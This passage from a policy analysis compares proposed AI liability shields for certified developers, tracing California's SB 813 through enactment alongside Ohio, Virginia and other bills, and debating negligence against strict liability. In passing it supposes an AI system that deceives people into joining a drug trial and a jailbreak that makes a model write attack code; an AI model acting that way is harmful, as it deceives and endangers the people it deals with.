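The hospital from the earlier example would almost certainly have lost. It might have proved recklessness with emails showing that a manager ordered the model's release after the developer's engineers warned that it would help hackers, but recklessness was not enough. If the developer had lied to its certifier, the hospital could have argued that the lie was intentional misconduct. But the text had no separate exception for certificates obtained by deception, so a judge might have rejected that argument on the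 ground that the developer never intended to harm the hospital.

The March text also lacked Ball's collective penalty, under which every developer a certifier has approved loses protection when the certifier loses its license. The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation, for instance after a model it had certified caused "a significant harm," but the bill did not specify whether the MRO's existing certificates would remain valid. Three groups opposing the bill said a developer would stay protected while the attorney general pursued revocation. They were probably right, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified on the day of the injury.

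### A presumption worth very little

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 in April 2025, after McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense. The 1 May version instead created "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care" if an MRO had certified the model. It removed all protection for deployers, the companies that put a developer's model to use. In the self-driving example, the family could sue the fleet company as if the certificate did not exist.

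The amendments also clarified that MROs would certify particular models and applications rather than companies. Ball proposes certifying the whole company instead. If the developer had updated its model a week before the attack on the hospital, the two sides might have disputed whether the certificate covered the new version. Under the bill, each MRO would decide which updates were big enough to require a new certificate.

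The hospital could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence "the court finds contrary to the presumption." The bill did not require this evidence to be especially strong. It would probably have been enough for an expert to testify that a reasonable developer would have run the test that this developer skipped. The hospital would need that expert even without a presumption.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage more people to sue. This is hard to believe, since the presumption favored defendants. The committee's other concern, that trials would become more complex, is more plausible, because the parties would also have argued about whether the certificate was valid and what it covered. A day in court costs the state about $10,500 in staff time.

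The May version would have required nearly as much of developers as the March version, but given them much less protection from lawsuits. They would still have had to submit to audits, report the risks they found and make whatever fixes the MRO demanded.

### How the shield disappeared

In January 2026 McNerney deleted the presumption and put no other legal protection in its place. The new text gave the attorney general's role to a California AI Standards and Safety Commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). Commissioners could own shares in AI companies only through funds and could not take a job with an IVO within a year of leaving the commission.

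Most of the certification scheme survived. IVOs would still audit developers, certify their models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short, but developers would get no protection from lawsuits for taking part. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) that the scheme "lacks clear incentives." TechNet was right about this, though it had also opposed the version of the bill with a shield. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, still told legislators that the bill combined "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives, although by then a certificate could help a developer in court only if a jury chose to give it weight.

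The Senate passed the bill 31–7, and McNerney rewrote it again in the Assembly. In the June 2026 version, the commission would write the safety standards itself. *Minimum compliance standards* would be used to test whether an AI system complied with state law, and *advanced safety standards* to test whether it went substantially further. IVOs would specialize in the advanced standards. This reversed Ball's division of labor, in which private certifiers write the standards and the public commission only supervises them.

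At a hearing in July, McNerney accepted an amendment on how courts would treat an audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an audit under one of the commission's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Later amendments removed the commission and both tiers of standards but kept a version of the clause about lawsuits.

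### What California enacted

Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, which the governor signed on 9 September, consists mostly of instructions to the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the requirements for becoming an IVO. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing one, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

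The agency must consider whether an applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it would assess. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO must report each year on its methods and any changes in its funding.

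California's final law drops both parts of the exchange, the certificate and the protection from tort lawsuits. The 2025 versions and the January 2026 version required certifiers to approve or reject particular models. Under the final law, an IVO is only an auditor whose expertise the state has recognized, and no developer has to hire one. The agency must also post a notice that publishing its requirements is not an endorsement of any AI system.

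Two provisions could still matter to the hospital:

- If someone has audited a model under "a standard identified under this chapter," the audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not decide it.
- The law does not create liability "solely" because a company failed to comply with a standard.

The first provision offers the weakest kind of protection, if it offers any. Developers could already show juries their audits. The provision might make it slightly easier to persuade a judge to admit one, but the judge could not treat a clean audit as a complete defense.

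Both provisions could also help the hospital. An audit that found weak safeguards against hacking would be at least as relevant as a clean one. Because of the word "solely," the hospital could probably cite the developer's failure to meet a standard as evidence of carelessness, as long as it had other evidence too.

The first provision leaves unclear which audits count. When legislators added it in July, the commission was going to publish audit standards, which would have made this fairly clear. The final law requires the agency only to "identify and consider" existing standards while it decides who qualifies as an IVO, and its working groups must help identify them. A court may have to decide whether a standard that the agency considered and rejected counts as "identified." The provision also does not require that an IVO perform the audit. A developer could apparently get the same small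 benefit from an ordinary auditor, so the provision gives it little legal reason to hire an IVO.

Developers might still want an IVO's approval because, as the Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025, it could earn them the trust of customers and government purchasers. That is a much weaker argument than the original one for the exchange, that developers would accept strict oversight because they feared lawsuits.

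On the same day, the governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In effect, AB 1405 covers auditors in general, while SB 813 covers those with special expertise in AI risks. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final version dropped this condition.

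### Ohio's presumption against liability

Representative Ty Mathews introduced Ohio's HB 628 in December 2025. The bill would have the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify that developers had reduced particular risks to an acceptable level (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 628*). Verification would be voluntary (Maisva, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, 2026).

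The bill's shield is a *presumption against liability*. A defendant would get it in a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage if it met three conditions:

1. A licensed IVO had verified the model or application at the time of the injury.
2. The IVO's license covered the kind of risk that led to the injury, and the IVO had checked this model for it.
3. The model fell within the IVO's market segment, if its license was limited to one.

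The second condition makes Ohio's shield narrower than California's first version. If an IVO had verified the developer's model only for the risk of encouraging self-harm, the developer would get no protection when a criminal used the model to break into the hospital. It would be protected only if an IVO licensed to verify models for the risk of cyberattacks had verified its model for that risk. California's March 2025 text did not limit protection to the risks the certifier had checked.

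If the developer met all three conditions, the hospital would have to prove that it had done at least one of the following:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through important false statements or omissions;
- failed to do what it had told the IVO it would do;
- failed to meet a condition on which the verification expressly depended;
- failed to tell the IVO about new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards or other information the IVO required;
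- failed to carry out a fix that the IVO had ordered.

The hospital would also have to prove that this misconduct was a *proximate cause* of its losses, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm for the law to recognize it. It would need clear and convincing evidence on both points, a higher standard than ordinary civil claims require.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. Suppose five respected experts testify for the hospital that any reasonable developer would have tested the model's hacking ability one more time. That would be strong evidence in an ordinary negligence case, but under Ohio's bill the hospital would still lose unless it also showed that the developer had been reckless or had breached its obligations to its IVO in one of the listed ways.

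Describing both Ohio's shield and California's second version simply as rebuttable presumptions is misleading because they presume different things. California's version presumed that the developer had taken care, so a plaintiff could overcome it with evidence of carelessness. Ohio's bill presumes that the defendant is not liable, which plaintiffs can overcome only with particular kinds of proof. It would probably also protect a defendant from strict product liability, which a presumption of care would not. In practice, Ohio's shield is closer to an affirmative defense with exceptions.

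Several of those exceptions do not require bad intent. A developer that told its IVO it would run the extra test and then forgot would have failed to do what it promised, but the same omission would be mere carelessness if it had never mentioned the test. Protection would therefore depend heavily on what the developer had promised and what the IVO had demanded. Developers would have a reason to promise as little as possible, and a less demanding IVO would make the shield easier to keep.

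The duty to disclose is the best part of the design because it gives a developer that wants to keep its protection a strong reason to report bad news promptly. If an engineer had written in an email that the model's safeguards against hacking were easy to get around, and nobody had told the IVO, the hospital could use the email as evidence that the developer had concealed a known weakness. Once the developer had reported the weakness, though, it could leave it unfixed unless the IVO ordered a fix, the IVO's rules already required one, or the inaction was itself reckless.

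Even with the email, the hospital might fail to prove causation. It would have to show that the IVO would have acted on the warning, probably by ordering a better safeguard or withdrawing its verification. It would then have to show that this would have stopped the criminal, who might still have found another way in or used a different company's model. This would be hard to prove in an ordinary case, and the higher standard of proof would make it much harder.

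### When an Ohio certifier fails

Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified caused a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, whether or not the IVO was at fault. California's 2025 versions let the attorney general decide whether to revoke the license. Ball would have the licensing body revoke a license only if the certifier had been negligent.

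This rule is probably too harsh. Even careful developers' safeguards sometimes fail, so a competent IVO that verified protection against hacking could expect to lose its license eventually. It might argue that the criminal caused the harm rather than the model. Otherwise it would depend on the attorney general, who could let it fix the problem first if the public interest required this. A rule this strict might deter good certifiers. The attorney general might also let IVOs fix problems so routinely that the threat of losing a license meant little.

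Revocation would apparently hurt every developer the IVO had verified, as in Ball's plan. A developer gets the presumption only if a *licensed* IVO had verified its model at the time of the injury. So once an IVO lost its license, its developers would probably be unprotected against new injuries until another IVO verified them. They would keep the presumption for earlier injuries, including the one that led to the revocation. This answers a question that Ball left open, but it would not help the hospital, because the developer would keep the presumption even if the attack proved that the IVO's standards were inadequate.

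The bill lets IVOs change their rules quickly, which supporters claim is one of the main advantages of private governance. An IVO could put a new test or requirement into effect as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject it. If the attorney general rejected it, the IVO would have 30 days to revise its plan and determine whether it needed to reassess any models. But an IVO could relax its standards just as quickly, so a developer might hold the presumption for six months under rules that the attorney general later found inadequate.

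### Where Ohio's bill stands

An Ohio House committee held three hearings on HB 628 in March 2026. Witnesses in favor included Fathom, Gillian Hadfield and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. One other witness appeared as an "interested party," and nobody testified against the bill. But in California, the state chamber of commerce and the trial lawyers' association both opposed the 2025 versions.

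The bill has nevertheless made little progress. In July 2026, FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* still listed the bill's referral to the committee that February as the last action. The session ends with the year, so if the bill does not pass by then, supporters would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

### Virginia and Connecticut

In January 2026 Delegate Cliff Hayes proposed a licensing scheme for IVOs in Virginia. The February text, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), was very close to Ohio's. The state would have licensed each IVO to verify particular risks, and the grounds for revoking a license were almost the same. The main difference was that Virginia's text had no liability provision, so a verified developer would have faced the same lawsuits as an unverified one.

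Legislators then replaced the scheme with a study, which the governor approved in April. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the legislature's technology commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether they can be measured, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost of a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The list of subjects does not include lawsuits, but a review of other states' practices would almost certainly cover Ohio's shield.

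The list does include the question of whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for AI risks. Every version of the exchange depends on the answer. Ohio's bill assumes that they do exist, since it would require each license applicant to propose measurable outcomes, with baselines and targets, for every risk the applicant wanted to verify. If nobody can yet measure how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a cyberattack, Ohio's attorney general would have no sound basis for deciding which IVOs deserve a license.

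Connecticut is pursuing a pilot program under a bill, SB 5. In 2026, TechNet cited it and Ohio's bill to California's legislators as evidence that developers could face several conflicting sets of best practices. Ball hopes instead that one certifier could satisfy several states. Ohio's bill and the first version of Virginia's were similar enough that an IVO could have submitted much the same plan in both states, which gives that hope some support.

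### Shields without certifiers

Some legislators would protect developers without requiring an outside body to check them. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve their clients. If a tool's mistake injured a client, the developer would be immune from a civil suit as long as it had published documentation of how the model worked and its limits, and had not been reckless. The act would not affect the hospital's case, because the user there was a criminal, not a professional serving a client.

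Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, covers much larger disasters. As introduced, it would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms," such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The hospital lost only $40 million, so it could still sue.

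This is the opposite of Ball's variant with a damage threshold, which keeps the full safe harbor for smaller incidents and weakens or removes it for disasters. The Illinois approach is harder to defend because it would relieve developers of liability for the worst outcomes without an independent check on whether their published protocols were any good. Both bills require much less of developers than certification does, and if either became law, fewer developers would have a reason to seek a certificate.

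### The hospital's case under each text

The table compares the shields, assuming that the developer held whatever certificate, verification or audit each text calls for.

| Text | Who is protected | For what harm | What defeats the protection | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's main proposal | The certified developer | Harm from other people's misuse of its models | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Loses if it can prove only ordinary carelessness |
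| SB 813, March 2025 | Anyone sued over a certified model | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Loses even if it can prove recklessness |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The developer of a certified model | Personal injury and property damage | Any admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption of care | Almost the same chance as without a shield |
| Ohio HB 628 | Anyone sued over a verified model | Personal injury and property damage from a risk that the IVO verified | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury | Loses if it can prove only ordinary carelessness |
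| SB 813 as enacted | Nobody | None | Not applicable; an audit is only evidence | The same chance as without a shield |

We can use the made-up numbers from earlier to estimate roughly what each shield is worth. Without a shield, the developer's expected loss was $4 million, based on a 50% chance that it owed a duty, a 40% chance that it was careless and a 50% chance that its carelessness caused the harm.

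Ball's safe harbor reduced the expected loss to $500,000. If the hospital had only a 1% chance of proving intentional misconduct, California's March 2025 version would have reduced it to $100,000. If the May presumption lowered the chance of a finding of carelessness from 40% to 38%, the expected loss would have been $3.8 million. Under Ohio's bill, it would be $800,000 if the hospital had a 10% chance of proving listed misconduct and a 40% chance of then proving causation, both to the higher standard. Under California's enacted law, it would still be about $4 million.

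Suppose the developer expects one such lawsuit a year and certification costs $1 million a year. Ohio's shield would save it $3.2 million, so it would join. California's presumption would have saved it $200,000, so it would have stayed out unless it had another reason to join. Legislators who weaken a shield to protect victims may therefore end up with a scheme that few developers join.

Even Ohio's shield would be worth less than this suggests, because courts usually apply the tort law of the state most closely connected to the injury. A developer verified in Ohio could expect the presumption to help if the hospital was in Cleveland, but probably not if it was in Chicago. About one American in thirty lives in Ohio, so if the developer faced one lawsuit like the hospital's each year, and its lawsuits were spread evenly across the population, Ohio's shield would save it only about $110,000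 a year. The exchange would be much more attractive if Congress or many states adopted it, which helps explain why Ball would prefer a federal law.

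## The case for leaving liability in place

Plaintiffs' lawyers, consumer groups and some legal scholars object to the protection from lawsuits that certified developers would receive. Business groups object mainly to the certifiers and the standards they would apply. All of them would rather keep today's tort law than accept the exchange, although Weil and some other scholars want to make that law stricter.

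### Certification as a ceiling

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of the first version of SB 813 gives the fullest official case against protecting developers from lawsuits. A company that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, and immunity takes that reason away. The committee feared that a developer would do only what its certifier required, with "little economic reason to continuously assess emerging risks."

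It contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards, but which the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have set a minimum for what developers must do, whereas SB 813 would in effect have set a maximum, because a developer that had done enough to keep its certificate would gain nothing in court by doing more.

The ceiling that certification places on safety effort matters most when a danger appears that the certifier did not foresee. Suppose that, three months after an annual audit, the developer's engineers discover a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attack code. The certifier's rules don't mention it, and fixing it would delay the next release. Without a shield, the engineers' manager has to consider that a jury might hear about the discovery and the decision to wait. Under California's March 2025 text, the manager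 could probably leave the problem until the next audit without any risk of losing a lawsuit. Ohio's bill handles this better, because a developer that hid the jailbreak from its certifier could lose its protection.

Supporters of the exchange reply that certifiers can raise their requirements whenever they learn something new, and faster than courts can. The objection also weakens as certification offers less protection from lawsuits. Under California's second version, a developer that did only what the certifier required would have faced nearly the same liability risk as one with no certificate.

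### Reasons not to look

In the committee's self-driving example, the fleet company knew about the software's problems, yet the dead pedestrian's family had nobody to sue. The attorney general could punish the certifier by revoking its designation, but that would not compensate the family.

The committee also worried about a fleet company that had not yet noticed any problems. The company would have lost its protection only for intentional misconduct, so its legally safest course was to avoid collecting evidence, such as a study of near misses, that might make a later crash look intentional.

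This effect would probably have been small under the March text, because that text protected reckless companies too, and knowingly running a risk usually counts as recklessness rather than intent. It could be larger under Ohio's bill, which protects anyone sued over a verified model unless they were reckless. A fleet company that tested the software, found the fault and kept driving would probably be reckless and lose its protection, while one that never tested it might be merely careless and keep it. Legislators can fix this and keep the exchange by protecting only the developer, as Ball proposes and California's second version did.

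### The people outside the bargain

A liability shield moves the cost of an injury from the developer to whoever was hurt. Three groups, led by the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, gave the committee the example of an armed AI drone that shoots down a passenger plane by mistake. If a certifier had approved the system, the victims' families could not have recovered damages from the developer, however reckless it had been.

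A broad liability shield can also cancel rights that legislators have granted elsewhere. The committee pointed to SB 243, a California bill, since enacted, that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The March text of SB 813 would have made it hard for a family to sue under SB 243 if a relative died after a certified chatbot encouraged suicide.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, think the case for liability is especially strong when the victim had no chance to bargain with the developer. A developer and its customers can divide the risk by contract. A business that fears a faulty model can ask for a warranty, or accept the risk in return for a lower price. The hospital in the earlier example could do neither, because it never dealt with the developer.

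Weil and Arnold therefore reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball, whose safe harbor covers harm from other people's misuse. Ball blames the criminal, while Weil and Arnold focus on the party that could have reduced the risk but would have no reason to without liability. If the criminal can't pay and the hospital can't sue the developer, the developer bears none of the loss, even though it is the only party with both the knowledge to make the model safer and the money to pay for its failures.

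### What a certificate is worth without a shield

Consumer Attorneys of California, the state's trial lawyers' association, argued that courts can take certification into account without a statute. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the association accepted that a certified developer could tell a jury it had taken reasonable care by meeting its certifier's standards. The jury might well agree if those standards were good, but the association saw no reason why a victim should lose because they were poor.

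This argument is strong because it rests on the cases in which a shield changes the outcome. Suppose victims bring 100 lawsuits against certified developers, and juries who hear about the certificates reject 80. A full shield changes the result only in the other 20, where the jury considered the certificate and still found the developer careless. If the juries were right in 15 of those cases and wrong in five, the shield corrects five mistakes but also denies compensation to 15 people who deserved it.

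Supporters of the shield could say that juries would be wrong far more often than that about such a technical subject. They could also point out that the developer has to pay lawyers even in the 80 cases it wins, and that a shield might end those cases at the outset. Both replies are reasonable, but a legislature could address legal costs more directly, for example by making it easier for judges to dismiss weak claims early.

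The association seems to have objected to the shield more than to the certifiers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed it as an opponent of the bill in January 2026. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its list of opponents that July, the bill no longer offered developers a shield, and the association was not on the list.

### A $5 million precaution

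The incentive argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a developer's model is expected to cause $100 million of harm to strangers. The developer could add a $5 million monitoring system that would prevent $20 million of that harm, but its certifier doesn't require one. Assume for now that victims can trace every injury, that courts make no mistakes, and that the developer cares only about money.

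The monitoring is worth having. It costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of harm, so society is $15 million better off with it. Whether the developer buys it depends on the legal rule:

| Legal rule | Developer's cost without monitoring | Developer's cost with monitoring | Its choice | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $85 million | Buys it | None |
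| Negligence, if courts expect the monitoring | $20 million | $5 million | Buys it | $80 million |
| Negligence, if courts don't expect it | None | $5 million | Skips it | $100 million |
| Full shield | None | $5 million | Skips it | $100 million |

Suppose a $5 million monitoring system would reduce the harm from a developer's AI from $100 million to $80 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so it buys the system to save $20 million in damages. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its carelessness. If a court would consider it careless to omit the system, the developer would owe $20 million without it, so it again buys the system. The victims bear the remaining $80 million because the developer took reasonable care. Under a full shield, the developer has no legal reason to spend more than the certifier requires.

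The exchange could also increase care in this example. If the certifier required the monitoring, the developer would probably buy it to keep its shield, even if no court had ever heard of such a system. So a shield encourages more care than negligence liability does when certifiers recognize good precautions before courts do, and less when courts would expect precautions that certifiers have left out. Weil and Arnold warn that a safe harbor would greatly reduce developers' incentives to take measures that are "not expressly required."

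Ball's safe harbor is a partial shield because it would not protect a grossly negligent developer. But skipping one optional monitoring system would rarely count as gross negligence, so in this example the safe harbor works like a full shield. The developer might still buy the monitoring to protect its reputation or win cautious customers.

### Precautions nobody has thought of

Strict liability can encourage a developer to invent new safeguards, which neither a certifier nor a court can demand before they exist. Suppose the monitoring system doesn't exist yet, but $3 million of research would give the developer a 50% chance of discovering it. Under strict liability, success would save the developer $15 million after paying for the system. The research is therefore worth $7.5 million on average, more than it costs, so the developer goes ahead. Under negligence, the developer has no such incentive,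 because a court would not blame it for lacking a system that did not exist. Discovering the system could even hurt the developer, since a jury might then expect the developer to use it.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI with driving. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the usual tests and not whether it should have released the model at all. But AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so the usual tests may not be enough, and the responsible choice may sometimes be to wait until someone develops better safeguards. This is a large part of why Weil favors strict liability for the harms that frontier models cause, a position he also took in *The Pros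 and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024).

Ramakrishnan thinks this account makes negligence sound weaker than it is. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find that releasing a dangerous model was careless in itself. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

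He is probably right that negligence law can cover some decisions to release a model. But it gives developers little reason to invent the monitoring system that doesn't exist yet. If a model does $100 million of harm and $1 billion of good, a court will not find its release negligent, and the developer has no legal reason to look for a way to prevent $20 million of the harm.

Strict liability, however, has a serious drawback of its own, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model did but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose an open-weight model would do $100 million of harm and $300 million of good, mostly by helping hospitals and other organizations defend their networks, but would earn its developer only $60 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $40 million by releasing the model, and if it withheld the model, everyone else would lose the benefits.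 Negligence law would let the developer release the model because its benefits outweigh its risks.

Weil answers that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the risks through higher prices. This works when the people who benefit are paying customers, but not when the model is free to download or when the benefit goes to someone else, such as a patient whose hospital avoids an attack because a security researcher used the model. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, with the easier rules of proof described earlier.

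One can reject strict liability and still oppose shielding developers from tort lawsuits. Ordinary negligence law already does the certifier's intended job, at least for precautions that a court would recognize, even if no one listed them beforehand.

### Liability when nobody agrees on the risk

Weil and Arnold give another reason to rely on liability, based more on how little anyone knows about AI risk than on the courts' wisdom. To write a safety rule, legislators have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is and which precautions work, but they can leave liability in place without agreeing on either. A developer that thinks the dangers are exaggerated should expect to pay very little. If it is wrong, it will pay more as the damage grows.

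Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon tax, which makes companies pay for the damage they do but lets them choose how to reduce it. Nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance, so Weil and Arnold would charge companies for the harm afterwards. Their approach requires victims to be able to identify the system that hurt them. They expect this will usually be feasible, though it may not be for models that people download and run privately.

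The same reasoning applies to insurance, which Fathom has named as one of the attractions of voluntary verification. Insurers could act as private inspectors, charging careless developers more and offering lower premiums for better safeguards. But Weil and Arnold point out that a company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to insure against liability. Under a full shield, a certified developer with excellent safeguards would pose almost the same risk to an insurer as one that had barely passed, so the insurer would have no reason to charge them differently.

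Weil and Arnold accept that limits on liability may make sense where unfounded claims are likely to be common. Their example is health care, where patients often suffer injuries even when everyone has been careful. They also welcome outside evaluation of AI developers, because the evidence it produces would make lawsuits and contracts work better. They would add certifiers without weakening tort law, which is close to what California eventually did.

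### Where lawsuits fail to deter

The $5 million example assumed that the developer would pay for every injury it caused. In practice, many victims would never find out which model was involved, or could not prove it. Suppose victims recover only a quarter of their losses. Even under strict liability, monitoring that prevents $20 million of harm then saves the developer only $5 million, exactly what it costs. If lawsuits also take five years and the developer discounts future payments at 10% a year, victims would have to recover about 40% of their losses for the monitoring to pay for itself.

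Weil acknowledges that some harms, such as AI-driven election interference, would give nobody a tort claim. He also describes a developer that publishes details of its model, prompting a rival to rush out a dangerous product. The rival's victims could not sue the first developer, even though its decision to publish made the harm more likely.

The need to trace harm to a particular model can even reward developers for taking more risk. Ramakrishnan explains that releasing a model's weights makes misuse more likely but also makes it harder for victims to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law partly corrects this because a jury can decide that releasing the weights was careless. Strict liability doesn't correct it, because a developer's care is irrelevant under that rule.

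#### Harm larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three levels of safety:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss from lawsuits | Expected harm to the public |
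|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The public needs the comprehensive program, which costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion more in expected harm. But under strict liability the developer would choose the basic program, because it would cost the developer $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

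Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer can avoid liability entirely by being careful. His numbers only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would pay $50 million and expect no liability, compared with $60 million for the basic program. If courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would stay with the basic one, because switching would cost another $190 million and avoid an expected loss of only $50 million. So even a perfectly accurate court could not make this developer as careful as the public needs it to be.

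Weil's solution is to award punitive damages after near misses. He imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The victims' losses might be modest, but the case would show that the system deceives people and might have done far worse elsewhere. A court would make the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as for the injuries.

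Punitive damages for near misses can cover catastrophic harm only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are ten, they can cover only ten times that loss. By the same reasoning, Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer would need at least 40 near misses per catastrophe, and courts would have to be willing to take everything it owned for each one, which is hard to imagine. Courts would also have to estimate how much harm a disaster that never happened would have caused.

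#### Delay, juries and evidence

Long delays in court are also dangerous. After a catastrophe, a developer may know for years that the eventual judgment will probably bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan worries that it would gamble on racing to build a more powerful model that might earn enough to save it. If this caused a second disaster, the developer would lose little more than it already expected to lose.

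Inconsistent juries weaken deterrence because developers have less reason to take care when juries treat careful and careless developers similarly. If juries find against careless developers 60% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time, taking care greatly reduces a developer's risk of losing. If the figures are 45% and 35%, developers pay about as much overall but gain little by taking more care. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could also discourage useful releases. He suggests that judges might need to dismiss more doubtful claims early, which negligence law already allows.

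Ramakrishnan is more troubled that a developer that investigates a danger creates documents a plaintiff can use to prove causation and perhaps win punitive damages. Ball similarly complains that tort law rewards silence. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because developers have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks.

Lawsuits also expose information. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and several later complaints make similar claims. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay, and evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. A shield that ended cases before plaintiffs saw any internal documents would remove this benefit. It is unclear whether lawsuits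 reveal more dangers than companies conceal for fear of being sued.

Ramakrishnan considers repairing tort law by statute. Legislators could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate a harm, or make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent auditors beforehand. He doubts that such changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

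That conclusion only partly supports the exchange, because it favors outside oversight alongside liability rather than in place of it. Supporters' best response is that a liability shield may be the only politically feasible way to get oversight if legislators won't compel developers to accept it.

Lawsuits can deter a developer from causing a $40 million loss much better than from causing a $200 billion one, so a legislature determined to offer protection would lose less deterrence by shielding developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, provided the oversight was strict, than from lawsuits like the hospital's. Ball's variant with a damage threshold does the reverse, shielding developers from smaller claims but not from catastrophic ones. Its advantage is that victims of a catastrophe could at least share whatever the developer owned.

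### Why business groups object

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet both opposed SB 813 while it still offered a shield from lawsuits, which is surprising if developers badly want that protection. This may be partly because both groups represent many companies that face few injury claims and would gain little from exchanging certification for protection. A maker of payroll software, for example, has less to fear from tort law than a frontier developer does.

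The chamber thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. It also complained that the bill didn't define its main terms, such as "heightened care" and "significant harm." The second term mattered because the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation after a significant harm, and nobody could have known whether the hospital's $40 million loss would qualify. The complaint about undefined terms is fair, but negligence law's "reasonable care" is no more precise, though it has the advantage that judges have spent a long time applying it to particular cases.

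Both groups also thought the certifiers would hear too little from industry. TechNet feared an "overly academic" approach that would emphasize public disclosures and overlook companies' internal testing and safeguards. Expertise and independence conflict here, since the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them. California's final law partly met the objection by including engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups.

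Industry's main alternative is to build on national and international standards. TechNet recommended the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Standards Institute, and said California's air-quality and motor-vehicle agencies had worked successfully through such bodies. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, noted that one international committee had published more than 20 AI-related standards. It argued that a separate California scheme could make the state an outlier when companies sell the same software across borders.

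The alliance would also require companies that use AI for high-risk purposes to run risk-management programs and assess the likely impact of their systems. Companies could base these programs on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This would be cheaper than hiring a certifier, and companies already use similar assessments for privacy. But each company would be judging its own safety, which is the problem certifiers are meant to solve.

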